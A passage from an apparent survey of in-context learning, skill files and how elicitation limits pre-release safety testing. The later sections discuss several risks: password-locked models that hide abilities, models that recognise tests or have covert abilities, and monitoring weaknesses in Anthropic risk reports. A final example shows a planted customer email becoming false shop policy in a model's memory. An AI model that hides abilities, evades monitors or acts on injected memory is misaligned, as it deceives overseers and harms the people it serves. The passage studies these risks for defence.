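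GPT-5 similarly failed to benefit from three examples when judging research methods, but this result is stronger evidence because the prompt had ten times as many. It still covers only one model, since superseded, and one number of examples. Li and colleagues did not try hundreds of examples, and they expect that a model with access to engineering software would probably solve the task. A user with such a model would not need to teach it structural mechanics.

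Chlon and Huang's experiments on predicting air pressure around wings suggest that the number of examples affects which method does better, although they did not use language models. A trained model beat an in-context learner in every run with 128 wing designs, but lost two of three runs with 32.

### Turning sixteen examples into a weight change

For simple tasks, a few examples can be enough for either method. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion weights, on six of them: antonyms, capital cities, past tenses, English to French, doubling a number and adding seven. They compared in-context learning with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains small additions to some of the weight matrices. The average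 percentages correct were:

| Examples | In the prompt | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | – | – |
| 4 | 77.7 | 68.1 | 70.4 |
| 8 | 85.1 | – | – |
| 16 | 89.3 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
| 32 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 89.8 |

Prompting did clearly better than both kinds of training with four examples and slightly better with sixteen. It then levelled off, while both kinds of training continued to improve. The early plateau makes sense for tasks like these, which mostly require task recognition.

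The main purpose of the study was to test a third method, in which a stronger model edits the small model's weights directly. The editor receives sixteen examples and can run the small model up to 50 times, but may not use the usual training algorithm. In most runs, it measured how the examples shifted the small model's internal activity, which amounts to finding a function vector, and wrote that shift into the weights. In the simplest edits, a changed unit adds roughly

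(k · x)² v

to the model's activity. Here v is the shift, x is the list of numbers at the current position, and k is a detector for the format of the prompt. When the text has the expected format, k · x is close to 1 and the unit adds v. In ordinary text it is close to 0 and the unit adds almost nothing.

Without examples in the prompt, the unedited model got almost every question wrong. After editing, its average accuracy ranged from 80.5% to 92.6% depending on the editor, counting unfinished edits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 typically changed 8,512 of the model's 494 million weights.

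Some of this success came from the editors' prior knowledge. About half of the runs examined included extra examples that the editor wrote itself. When Skianis and Likas forbade this, Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 85.8% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 81.0%, compared with 86.5% to 88.2% for four kinds of fine-tuning. At best, therefore, the method roughly matches fine-tuning when both use only the sixteen examples.

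The edits also worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. Accuracy fell to 13% in a question-and-answer format that Fable 5.1 had not seen. Ordinary fine-tuning had the same problem to a lesser degree. On five other new wordings, the fine-tuned models scored 17% to 30%, while the original model scored 80% with sixteen examples in the new wording. A user can rewrite the examples whenever the format changes, but a change to the weights may depend on the format used to make it.

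Other research gives more reason to be cautious about editing weights directly. *WeightBench* (2026) found that models still lack the precision to repair large language models without seriously damaging them elsewhere. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) discusses an earlier edit that raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. It warns that an editor may find such a change by searching, without understanding what the weights do.

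### When to use the prompt and when to train

The prompt is the better choice for new facts that a model must combine or use in an unexpected direction. It is also faster to set up and easier to undo. An employee can correct a price list in the context for the next request, and deleting the list removes its effect on later requests. Training can have side effects that are harder to isolate. After Skianis and Likas used LoRA to teach the small model one task, its accuracy with sixteen examples of the other tasks fell by an average of 12.6 points. The owner can restore the old weights, but this also removes everything the training added.

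Training is the better choice for a skill that depends on patterns across thousands of cases, if someone has those cases and informative answers to them. It can also be cheaper for heavy use. Sending a 20,000-token manual with each of 10,000 requests adds 200 million input tokens. Services can reduce this cost by storing the processed manual, but a model that has learned the material doesn't need the manual in its prompt, and its new skill remains available in every conversation.

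A developer can combine few-shot prompting with further training by fine-tuning a model on prompts that contain examples. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested this with four open models on translation, database queries and other tasks. Models trained with randomly chosen examples gained little from closely related examples later. Models trained only with similar examples did worse when no close match was available, and were more likely to copy an answer from the prompt. Training with a mixture of random and similar examples avoided both problems.

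## How users and developers adapt deployed models

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the examples, but people who use deployed models seem to write few examples themselves. Programmers and teachers mostly adapt a model with instructions and reference material. The number of ready-made skill files has also grown very quickly. In trials, a good skill file greatly improved a model's results on specialised work, while a poor one made them worse.

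### What ordinary users type

Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, recruited 937 US adults in November 2024. Each had to take at least five turns with ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, to gather information on an assigned topic, such as immigration or artificial sweeteners, for an imagined discussion with people they knew. The researchers then checked 4,154 prompts for eight strategies, including giving an example, asking for a particular style and telling the model to play a role.

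They report that 19.1% of users (179 of all 937 participants) applied at least one strategy and 0.4% (3 of the 747 whose conversations the team could retrieve and use) gave an example. With 747 as the denominator for both, the first figure would be 24%. The examples were not necessarily demonstrations. One participant wanted to compare the risk of a Covid vaccination with an everyday risk, and gave driving to the supermarket as an example of an everyday risk.

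The assigned task probably explains much of this result. Someone who asks about sweeteners has no procedure to teach, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that examples are less relevant to information seeking than to other tasks. The task may also have inflated the use of the most common strategy, giving background information, because participants tended to repeat the scenario from their instructions. Participants who were more educated or leaned Democrat used more strategies.

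In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. Among prompts that asked the model to perform a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. For example, a user might write "to English" instead of "translate this to English". Prompts that contained only pasted material, with no instruction, rose from 3.9% to 7.6% of all requests.

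The 2025 sample contained more follow-up messages, which can rely on earlier turns, but the share that named the action also fell among opening prompts, from 67.6% to 55.4%. Shared conversations may differ from private ones. ChatGPT also gained many users between the two years, so the change may reflect new users more than changes in existing users' habits.

Šekrst and Karlić associate few-shot prompting with technical users. In a preliminary look at prompts from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, they found a trend toward more explicit requests, but they did not count examples. A user can also supply a demonstration without writing one, as with "Do the same for the rest", one of the follow-ups they quote. If the model has just handled the first item well, that item and its answer are already in the context, and the user is asking the model to treat them as a pattern. Counting only the examples that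 users typed would miss this kind of in-context learning.

### What programmers put into software

Programmers write prompts that their software reuses with different inputs. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, collected 57,640 distinct prompts of this kind from Python code on GitHub. A language model labeled which of 12 techniques each prompt used, and a manual check of 1,200 labels found 98.5% correct.

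Assigning the model a role, such as "expert doctor", made up over 45% of all technique uses. Requests for output in a format software can read made up 12.9%, and instructions that divide the task into steps made up 10.3%. "Output demonstrations" made up only 3.34%. These are sample answers without their inputs, so they mainly show the form an answer should take.

The study puts demonstrations with both an input and an output in a separate category, "few-shot input/output examples". This category ranks below the third most common technique, which accounts for 10.3% of uses. Six other techniques account for about 80% of uses, leaving about 20% for few-shot examples and five more techniques. Because a prompt can use several techniques, these figures don't show what percentage of prompts contain examples.

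The layout of the prompts also suggests that demonstrations are uncommon. Programmers can write demonstrations as earlier exchanges between user and assistant, but only about 5% of chat-format prompts had more than three messages, and about half of those alternated between the two roles. However, programmers can also write several demonstrations inside a single message.

Programmers much more often gave the model material to work on. About 89% of the prompts included supporting context, and the software usually inserted new context each time it sent the prompt. The prompts contained an average of 2.28 constraints, such as limits on length or style, and the most complex prompt had 155.

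Public code excludes most company software, and the collection covers only two common ways of calling a model. A technique's popularity is also poor evidence of its value. Basmov and colleagues note that role assignment remains widespread even though other studies report it has limited effect on recent models. Programmers may also be omitting examples that would help.

### Chatbots that teachers built

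Teachers can now adapt a model for their students without programming. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 217 chatbots that 85 educators built during an online training programme. The educators used Playlab, a nonprofit platform where an author writes instructions in ordinary language and can attach files. The typical chatbot had about 300 words of instructions, and 70% had at least one reference file, such as a syllabus, a marking guide or a textbook. The programme required everyone to build a chatbot, so the study does not show how many teachers would build one unprompted.

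Fifteen of the educators released 35 chatbots, which had 900 conversations with their intended users, mostly students. The researchers themselves used in-context learning to find out how the chatbots failed. They gave GPT-5.6-Sol definitions of 29 kinds of failure and ten labeled conversations, then asked it to label the rest. On 45 conversations it had not seen, its agreement with the final human labels was 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two people who labeled the same conversations separately was 0.71.

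In 53.8% of conversations, the chatbots skipped a step that the teacher required, and in 16.6% they broke an explicit restriction. They gave students too much information or asked too many questions at once in 37.1%, and gave incorrect content in 10.1%. The chatbots therefore failed to follow the teacher's procedure more often than they got facts wrong. Similarly, models on CL-bench often met most of a task's criteria but missed a few.

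Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the most common failures by adding text to the context. They kept each teacher's instructions and added six more, each aimed at one type of failure. The model also opened with an introduction and worked from a list of the teacher's requirements that it had extracted beforehand. The team randomly assigned 200 college students to original or modified versions of ten chatbots. The percentages of conversations with each failure were:

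| Failure | Original chatbot | With added text |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required step | 43.9 | 32.2 |
| Gave too much information | 39.7 | 7.6 |
| Asked several questions at once | 27.7 | 1.1 |
| Broke a restriction | 12.1 | 5.0 |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.3 | 2.1 |
| Gave away the answer too early | 6.0 | 9.8 |

The added text made the conversations much easier to manage but did less to make the chatbots follow the teacher's procedure. It may also have made them give answers too early, a problem none of the six instructions addressed. The students were playing a role, and the study did not measure what they learned. Still, because assignment was random, the study is good evidence that the same added text can improve chatbots by different authors without extra effort from their users.

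### How a skill file works

A teacher's instructions on Playlab belong to one chatbot, whereas a skill file is a separate package that other people can copy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, describe the usual format as a folder with a required text file called SKILL.md. The folder may also hold scripts, templates, reference documents or worked examples. The repair shop's employee could save the shop's labeling rule like this:

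```
---
name: sort-repair-messages
description: Labels the repair shop's customer messages "mib" or "tol".
---
Label a message "mib" if it names a day of the week.
Label every other message "tol".
Ignore the product and the customer's tone.
Reply with the label only.
```

Examples:
The kettle broke on Monday. → mib
The lamp is on the table. → tol
```

The software that runs the model loads the file in stages:

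1. It gives the model the name and description of each available skill.
2. If a description fits the user's request, the model opens that skill's SKILL.md file, and the full text enters the context.
3. The model follows the instructions and, if necessary, opens the reference documents or runs the scripts.

The model at first sees only the skills' descriptions, so a user can install many skills without filling the context. However, the model may never open a useful file if its description is vague. The employee no longer has to explain "mib" every morning, and a colleague who copies the folder doesn't need to know the rule.

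Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 skills on GitHub, in online marketplaces and in partners' collections in spring 2026, up from about 37,000 in January. They removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so the number of different skills is lower. The typical SKILL.md file was about 1,200 tokens long. About 60% of the skills the team could download consisted of that file alone, so their creators needed to write only text.

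### What expert-written skills add

Li and colleagues tested skills on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, natural science and cybersecurity. Contributors supplied both the tasks and the skills, which gave general guidance rather than answers. The team ran 18 combinations of model and software, and each combination attempted every task three times with skills and three times without. An automatic test passed or failed each attempt. The task instructions never mentioned the skills, so the models had to find them.

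With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The smallest gain, for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, could be due to chance, but most of the others were too large for that. To compare models with different starting points, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement each one achieved:

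g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (100 − pass rate without)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in a program called OpenHands, rose from 51.5% to 67.3% with the skills. That makes g 15.8 / 48.5, or about 33%, which means the skills in effect removed a third of its failures.

In one task, models had to list river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, they tried simple thresholds or unsuitable statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. A skill containing the US Geological Survey's method and the commands to run it raised the pass rate to 68.5%. The models had probably met this standard method in training, so the skill may have helped them choose it more than it taught them something new, which would be closer to task recognition than to task learning.

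Average gains ranged from 28.8 points in natural science to 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. Li and colleagues suggest that models gain most in fields whose procedures are rare in pretraining text. A good skill could also make up for a weaker model. MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of attempts with skills, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 passed without them.

Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1. The longest documentation added only 0.7 points, but this figure is based on five tasks. The set-up also kept just the latest 8,000 or so tokens of the interaction in context, which may have put long files at a disadvantage. Scores fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes because the skill prescribed an elaborate method where a simpler one would have worked.

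The average gain is optimistic because the researchers accepted only tasks that were much easier with skills and chose skills from the top quarter for quality. On their 12-point scale, the skills in the benchmark averaged 10.1, while those in general circulation averaged 6.2. The study also lacked a control with unrelated text of the same length, although extra text alone is unlikely to explain a change like the one on the flood task. The models tested are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may need less guidance or follow it better.

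### Skills that models write

Li and colleagues also had three models write their own skills. One session read the task and wrote a skill without solving the task, and a new session then attempted the task with that skill. The pass rates, in per cent, were:

| Model and software | No skills | Skills the model wrote | Expert-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
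| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The models did worse with their own skills than with none. This does not prove that the skills were badly written, because in most of the GPT-5.5 and Gemini runs that the team examined, the second session never opened them. In one Claude run, writing the skill took so long that the model never produced an answer. Other skills contained confident mistakes. One told the model to treat the measurements in a 3D scan as millimetres, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. (The researchers later changed that task's test to accept the millimetre reading too, so it is a weaker example than it first appears.)

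Skills can work much better when they draw on experience that the model does not start with. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded models' earlier attempts at tasks and condensed them into skill files. For each file they used five attempts, with different mixtures of successes and failures. The success rates for GPT-5.3-Codex on three benchmarks, in per cent, included:

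| Source of the skill | Terminal-Bench 2 | SkillsBench | Terminal-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 59.4 | 50.8 | 53.9 |
| Five successful attempts | 75.5 | 72.5 | 74.5 |
| Five failed attempts | 51.6 | 45.0 | 43.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern, with skills from successful attempts improving its scores on all three benchmarks and skills from failures lowering them. When a skill was written from three successes and two failures, Gemini scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 if the skill's author knew which attempts had succeeded and 40.0% if not.

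Jiang and colleagues also gave models cleaned-up records of the same attempts instead of a skill. Across matched tests, models succeeded in 61.9% of cases with skills, 55.9% with the records, and 59.1% with neither. The records often included long explorations and dead ends, and models that used them ran out of time more often. The skills and records came from the same experience, so the difference in results lies in how the text presented it.

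The researchers had a language model compare runs with and without skills to see how the skills helped. In 65.7% of cases, the skill mainly gave the model a workable procedure, such as an order of steps or a list of checks. It mainly supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5% of cases. Failures to set up the computer environment fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, but mistaken algorithms remained almost as common. In 10% of runs with skills, the model misapplied or ignored the guidance, for example by following a step whose conditions no longer held.

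The skills behind the 4.5% figure came from models' own attempts, so they could contain little that a model did not already know or could not discover while working. The figure therefore does not show that skills in general rarely teach models facts. An expert can write a skill containing facts that practice on other tasks would not reveal, such as a company's unpublished rules or the quirks of a laboratory instrument.

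### From a document to a skill

A model can also write a skill from a document it has never seen. *From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic method for this called Ctx2Skill. One copy of a model reads the document and writes questions with marking criteria. A second copy answers them using a skill file, and a third marks the answers. Further copies study the failures and revise the file. If the questions are too easy, the method also revises the instructions for writing them to make the next round harder.

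Over many rounds, the questions can become so strange that the skill file fills up with advice for unusual cases. The method therefore saves every version of the file and tests them all on some of the hardest and easiest questions from the whole process. It keeps the version with the highest value of

(hard questions solved + 1) / (hard questions + 1) × (easy questions solved + 1) / (easy questions + 1)

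Suppose there are five hard questions and five easy ones. A version that solves three hard questions and all five easy ones scores 4/6 × 6/6, or 0.67. A version that solves four hard questions but only two easy ones scores 5/6 × 3/6, or 0.42, so the method rejects it despite its better result on hard questions.

On CL-bench, the skills raised the share of tasks solved from 21.1% to 25.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 11.1% to 16.5% for GPT-4.1. The models still had the full document in context, so the skill file added no information, and the gain must have come from presenting the material in a more usable form. Unlike the models that wrote skills for SkillsBench, these models had a document to draw on and tested their drafts. But the method has no outside check, so if the model misreads a rule when it writes the questions, the mistake can end up in the skill.

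### How one author can help many users

Writing a good skill takes expertise, but using one may take very little. On SkillsBench, models found and used skills that the task instructions never mentioned, so a person could benefit from an installed skill without knowing what it contains. The skill's writer has to work out the right method only once, and others can then copy the file with almost no effort. The benchmark's skills also helped models from several companies, so the file is not tied to one company's model.

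One capable author could therefore improve the results of many people who could not have written the instructions themselves. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues counted skill files, not the people who load them, and their trials had no human users. The closest evidence comes from the teachers' chatbots, which had 15 authors and were used in 900 conversations. Users did not have accounts, so it is unknown how many people took part. Use was also very uneven, with five of the 35 chatbots accounting for 56% of the conversations and half having fewer than ten each.

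If the inference is right, the rarity of prompting strategies among ordinary users is weak evidence of how much they could gain from in-context learning, because they would only need to install a skill or use a product that includes one. This could narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled users that Xue and colleagues observed, at least on tasks for which someone has written a good skill file.

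Models may struggle to find the right skills in a large collection. Jiang and colleagues gave models between 5 and 100 skills to choose from, including the right ones for the task. As the collection grew, the right skills went from 29.6% of those the models used to 3.3%, but success rates stayed between about 36% and 39%. The models may have coped well with irrelevant skills or found related ones that also helped, or skills may have made little difference in these runs.

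Mistakes in a skill can spread as easily as good advice. If a popular skill contains a wrong unit conversion, everyone who loads it may get the same wrong answer, and users who chose the skill because they lack expertise are unlikely to notice. The author can correct the original, but anyone who made a copy will keep the mistake until they replace their copy.

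## What examples mean for safety tests before release

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, but users can keep writing new examples and skill files for as long as the model is in use. A low test score is therefore reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform about as well as any later user will. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to perform at its best. No tester can try every context a user might write, and recent reviews of Anthropic's models show that evaluators already struggle to establish how much the strongest models can do.

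### From a low score to a claim about risk

Let D be the score at which an ability becomes dangerous, T the best score that testers reach, and U the best score that users will later reach with the same weights. The developer wants to know whether U is below D but can measure only T. A low T settles the matter only if

U − T < D − T

In words, whatever users add must be smaller than the distance between the test score and the threshold.

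Suppose a developer has 200 tasks that measure skill at breaking into computer networks, and sets the threshold D at 60%. The model solves 82 of the tasks (41%) zero-shot and 126 (63%) with eight solved tasks in its context. The weights are the same in both tests, so a developer who ran only the first would release a model that could already pass the threshold. Apart from luck in sampling, a score is a lower limit on what a model can do, so a low score doesn't rule out a higher one with a better context.

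Developers can allow for this with a safety margin. If better contexts could remove a share g of the model's failures, then U = T + g(100 − T), and U stays below D only if

T < (D − 100g) / (1 − g)

Expert-written skill files removed about a third of GPT-5.5's failures on SkillsBench. With g at one third and D at 60, the test score has to be below 40%, and the model in the example misses that limit by a point. With g at one half, it would have to be below 20%. Nobody knows the right g for a dangerous task, and the gain on a single task can be much larger than the average, as it was for the flood task on SkillsBench.

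Users also get far more attempts than testers do. If one context in a thousand would take the model past the threshold, a team that tries 50 has a 95% chance of finding none (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95), while 10,000 users who try one each will almost certainly find at least one. This calculation understates testers' chances relative to users', because testers choose their contexts with more skill than a random user and most users are not looking for anything dangerous. But only one user has to succeed, because that user can save the context as a file and share it.

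A person who can write correct demonstrations of a dangerous procedure may already be able to carry it out, in which case the model adds little. This is a reason to expect demonstrations to help less with misuse than with office work. The argument is weaker when someone else uses the demonstrations, or when their author doesn't need the ability, as when a skill file is condensed from a model's own successful attempts.

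Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it as standard to run cybersecurity tests without the safeguards that come with released models. This gives testers an advantage over users of the company's service, who have to get past those safeguards as well as find a good context. However, switching off a filter doesn't teach a model a procedure, and people who run downloaded weights can avoid the company's filters too.

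### What later users have got out of the same weights

Davidson and colleagues made the general case in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They surveyed techniques applied after the main training, including better prompts, tools, and software that chooses among several answers. They compared these techniques by estimating how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Many of the gains were large and cost little compared with the original training, and a wide range of people could achieve them. The models they covered are now several generations old, so the paper's method is more useful than its estimates.

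Testers can't easily tell whether they have found everything a model can do, because they have no known answer to check against. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues addressed this by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability in full without the password.

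Those demonstrations changed the model's weights, so the experiment gives little evidence about what few-shot prompting can recover. The result is still good news for developers, because they can fine-tune their own models before release and most users of a company's service cannot. But it concerns abilities a model already has, not new procedures or unpublished facts, and for new facts a prompt often works better than training. A thorough tester would therefore use both fine-tuning and prompting.

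Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Context Language Models* that there can still be much room to improve how a model handles its context. Their software copies the context into a file that the model can edit with ordinary commands, and the model sees the saved version on its next turn. A model might, for example, delete failed searches or keep a running list of untried ideas. With Qwen3.6-27B, this method was 11.4% more accurate than the strongest earlier method on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research across many documents, and used less computing. On a test of programming in a terminal, it matched the best earlier accuracy.

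The team then improved the model's written instructions without touching its weights:

1. The model attempts a set of practice tasks with the current instructions.
2. A stronger model, or the same one, reads the records of those attempts and proposes new instructions.
3. The software tries each proposal on a second set of tasks and keeps the best.
4. After the last round, the team runs the winning instructions once on tasks that it has held back.

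On the held-back tasks, the new instructions raised accuracy by up to 35.9 points. The tasks came from the team's own ContextBench, which tests simple record-keeping, such as updating a Sudoku board as a user sends in moves. They don't test dangerous abilities, and the experiments allowed only 32,000 tokens of context, where managing context well matters more than it would with a million. The method still matters for safety tests, because anyone with tasks that a computer can mark could run the same loop. A tester who finished in August 2026, using the best technique then available, could have underestimated a model even if its weights never changed afterwards.

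People who have a model's weights can adapt it further by training it. Shao and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to manage its own context, and its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 28.8% to 42.5%.

### The limits of independent testing

A tester can also look for an upper limit on a model's capabilities by setting tasks so hard that failing them would rule out more dangerous abilities. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried this in June on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested before had solved, and METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities of Mythos 5" with these tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend from earlier models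 and a little additional information from Anthropic.

Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to put first. An experienced researcher might be able to correct some of this with a page of procedural advice, the kind that Jiang and colleagues' skill files mostly contained. Failures like these are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting limit than failures that persist even with good guidance.

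For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on past trends and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. Ten days is a short time to find what users will discover over months, though the benchmark scores gave METR far more data than it could have collected itself.

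Developers face the same shortage of hard tests. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Models had reached the top of the scale on most tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. People who work with a model every day have probably found good ways to prompt it, which gives a survey an advantage over a benchmark. But the views of 16 people from the company that made the model are weak evidence for a claim about catastrophic risk.

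### What rules and company policies ask for

The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as potential misusers could, with tools and software like those the model will have in use. It also requires a safety margin for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. These two requirements correspond to raising T and to keeping it well below D. The Code can't supply the value of g, so a developer has to guess how skilled and patient a misuser would be.

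Anthropic assesses its models under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has revised several times. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for help with biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to the dates each report covers. Changing a threshold makes scores from different years harder to compare, even when there is a good reason for the change.

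Nathan Calvin objected that the third version of the policy dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. The dispute matters for elicitation because retesting protects people only if a bad result leads to action. A developer that finds a dangerous ability six months after release can tighten its filters or withdraw the model from its service, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

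In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) proposed regular assessments of a whole company, which it described as "much more promising" for misalignment risk than assessing one model on its release. Misalignment here means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Regular assessment also helps with the problem of later elicitation, because each round can use the best contexts people have found since the last one.

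### When a safety case rests on limited ability

Later elicitation doesn't threaten every argument for a model's safety to the same degree. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that it has no inclination to, or that safeguards would stop it. In rough form:

p(catastrophe) = p(able) × p(tries, if able) × p(safeguards fail, if it tries)

Invented values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 for the three factors give a risk of 1 in 10,000. If better contexts raise the first factor tenfold, to 0.2, the risk is still only 1 in 1,000. But if the evidence for the second and third factors is too weak to rely on, the only defensible upper limit on the risk is the first factor, which better contexts have raised from 2% to 20%.

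Anthropic's August 2026 report uses all three kinds of argument. Its first main claim is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning abilities to act without being noticed. Other claims concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether the company's safeguards would limit the harm. The report lists among its limitations that the models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Recognising tests more often would make their behaviour in tests a poorer guide to how they behave outside tests.

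Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of this case in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

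That places METR's agreement close to the second case in the calculation, which depends mostly on the first factor. A better context could weaken such an agreement without a new model or a change to the weights. Even someone with good intentions could supply that context. A memory file that describes a company's code, review process and past mistakes helps a model do its job, but it would also help a misaligned model avoid notice.

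Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from this source less likely in outside use than in its own internal use. If that is right, the most important contexts are ones the company already has. It could run its tests with the memory files, skills and software its staff use, which is easier than anticipating what millions of outside users will write.

Limited ability has become harder to rely on as evidence that a model is safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because of the limited abilities of the model, Claude Opus 4. A year later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR had much more non-public data for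 this assessment than for the October one. An early warning threshold is meant to leave room for error, so there is less room for gains from better contexts when a model may already have passed it. The review appeared on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date it concerned, and users can write many new skill files in that time.

### Whether strong models still gain from context

One reply is that the problem is shrinking. Strong models now solve school mathematics as well without examples as with them. If a model shows its full ability zero-shot, a zero-shot test is enough to measure it.

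The reply holds where the zero-shot score has risen close to 100%, because a test without examples would then have shown the ability. But a context can contain more than examples.

Results on newer models show large gains from the other parts. On SkillsBench, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gained more than the average from expert-written skills when they ran in their makers' software. The strongest case is GPT-6 Astra, which rose from 62.7% to 98.6% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with a better memory setup. If 80% had been a danger threshold, the standard test would have wrongly placed the model below it.

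*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. Qiu expects stronger models to need less help with how material is worded, selected and arranged, but expects models of any strength to benefit from information they cannot have learned in training, such as a repository's current code or a company's private records. This is a prediction from a position paper with no experiments of its own. The mathematics and skill-file results fit it fairly well, but the ARC-AGI-3 result does not, because the better setup added no outside information and only kept more of what the model had already worked out.

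Qiu also cites a formula that Montgomery and colleagues fitted to results on three tasks. It makes performance the product of one term that grows with training computation and another that grows with the length of the prompt, as long as the prompt fits in the window:

performance = f(training) × g(context)

Both terms level off eventually. If a longer prompt raises g from 0.6 to 0.8, a weak model with f = 0.5 gains 10 points and a strong one with f = 0.9 gains 18. On this formula the stronger model gains more from a better context, which is the opposite of the assumption in the reply. Three tasks are too few to settle this, and the formula fails for school mathematics, where the gain has disappeared. The safest course is to measure the gain for each dangerous ability separately. Developers can mostly do this by repeating their existing tests with demonstrations, skill files and the best available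 software added.

### Recording and retesting stored context

A safety test before release, however thorough, covers only the contexts that existed at the time. Memory notes, summaries and skill files change from week to week, and Qiu points out that these changes can alter a system's behaviour after its model has passed a safety evaluation. A hostile web page can insert instructions into the context, a false summary can carry an error from one session to the next, and many small updates can gradually change what a model refuses to do. Qiu therefore treats the model and the software that supplies its context as a single unit, and proposes that organisations keep records of both.

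Suppose the repair shop lets a model answer its email and keep notes. A customer writes that refunds under £200 need no approval, and the model saves this as shop policy. The next day it starts to approve refunds that the owner would have refused. The model's weights are the same ones that passed the developer's tests, so repeating those tests without the saved notes would not reveal the problem.

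Under Qiu's proposals, the note would include a record of where it came from and whether that source had permission to add it. The software would save each version of the notes, and the shop would test the model's behaviour again after an update. When something went wrong, an incident record would link the decision to a particular document, tool result, note or model update. Qiu wants restoring notes to be separate from reverting the model, so the owner could restore yesterday's notes without going back to an older model. Users would hear about any important change in the system's behaviour.

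Qiu's formula for the value of one item in a context could help with the tracing. It compares average results with the item in place and with the item removed or replaced:

ΔU = E[U | context] − E[U | context without the item]

U usually measures how well a task went, but it can also count errors. If the model wrongly approves 40 of 100 test refunds with the customer's note in its memory and 2 without it, the note accounts for 38 of the 40 errors. Testers have to remove the note deliberately, because days when it happened to be absent might differ in other ways.

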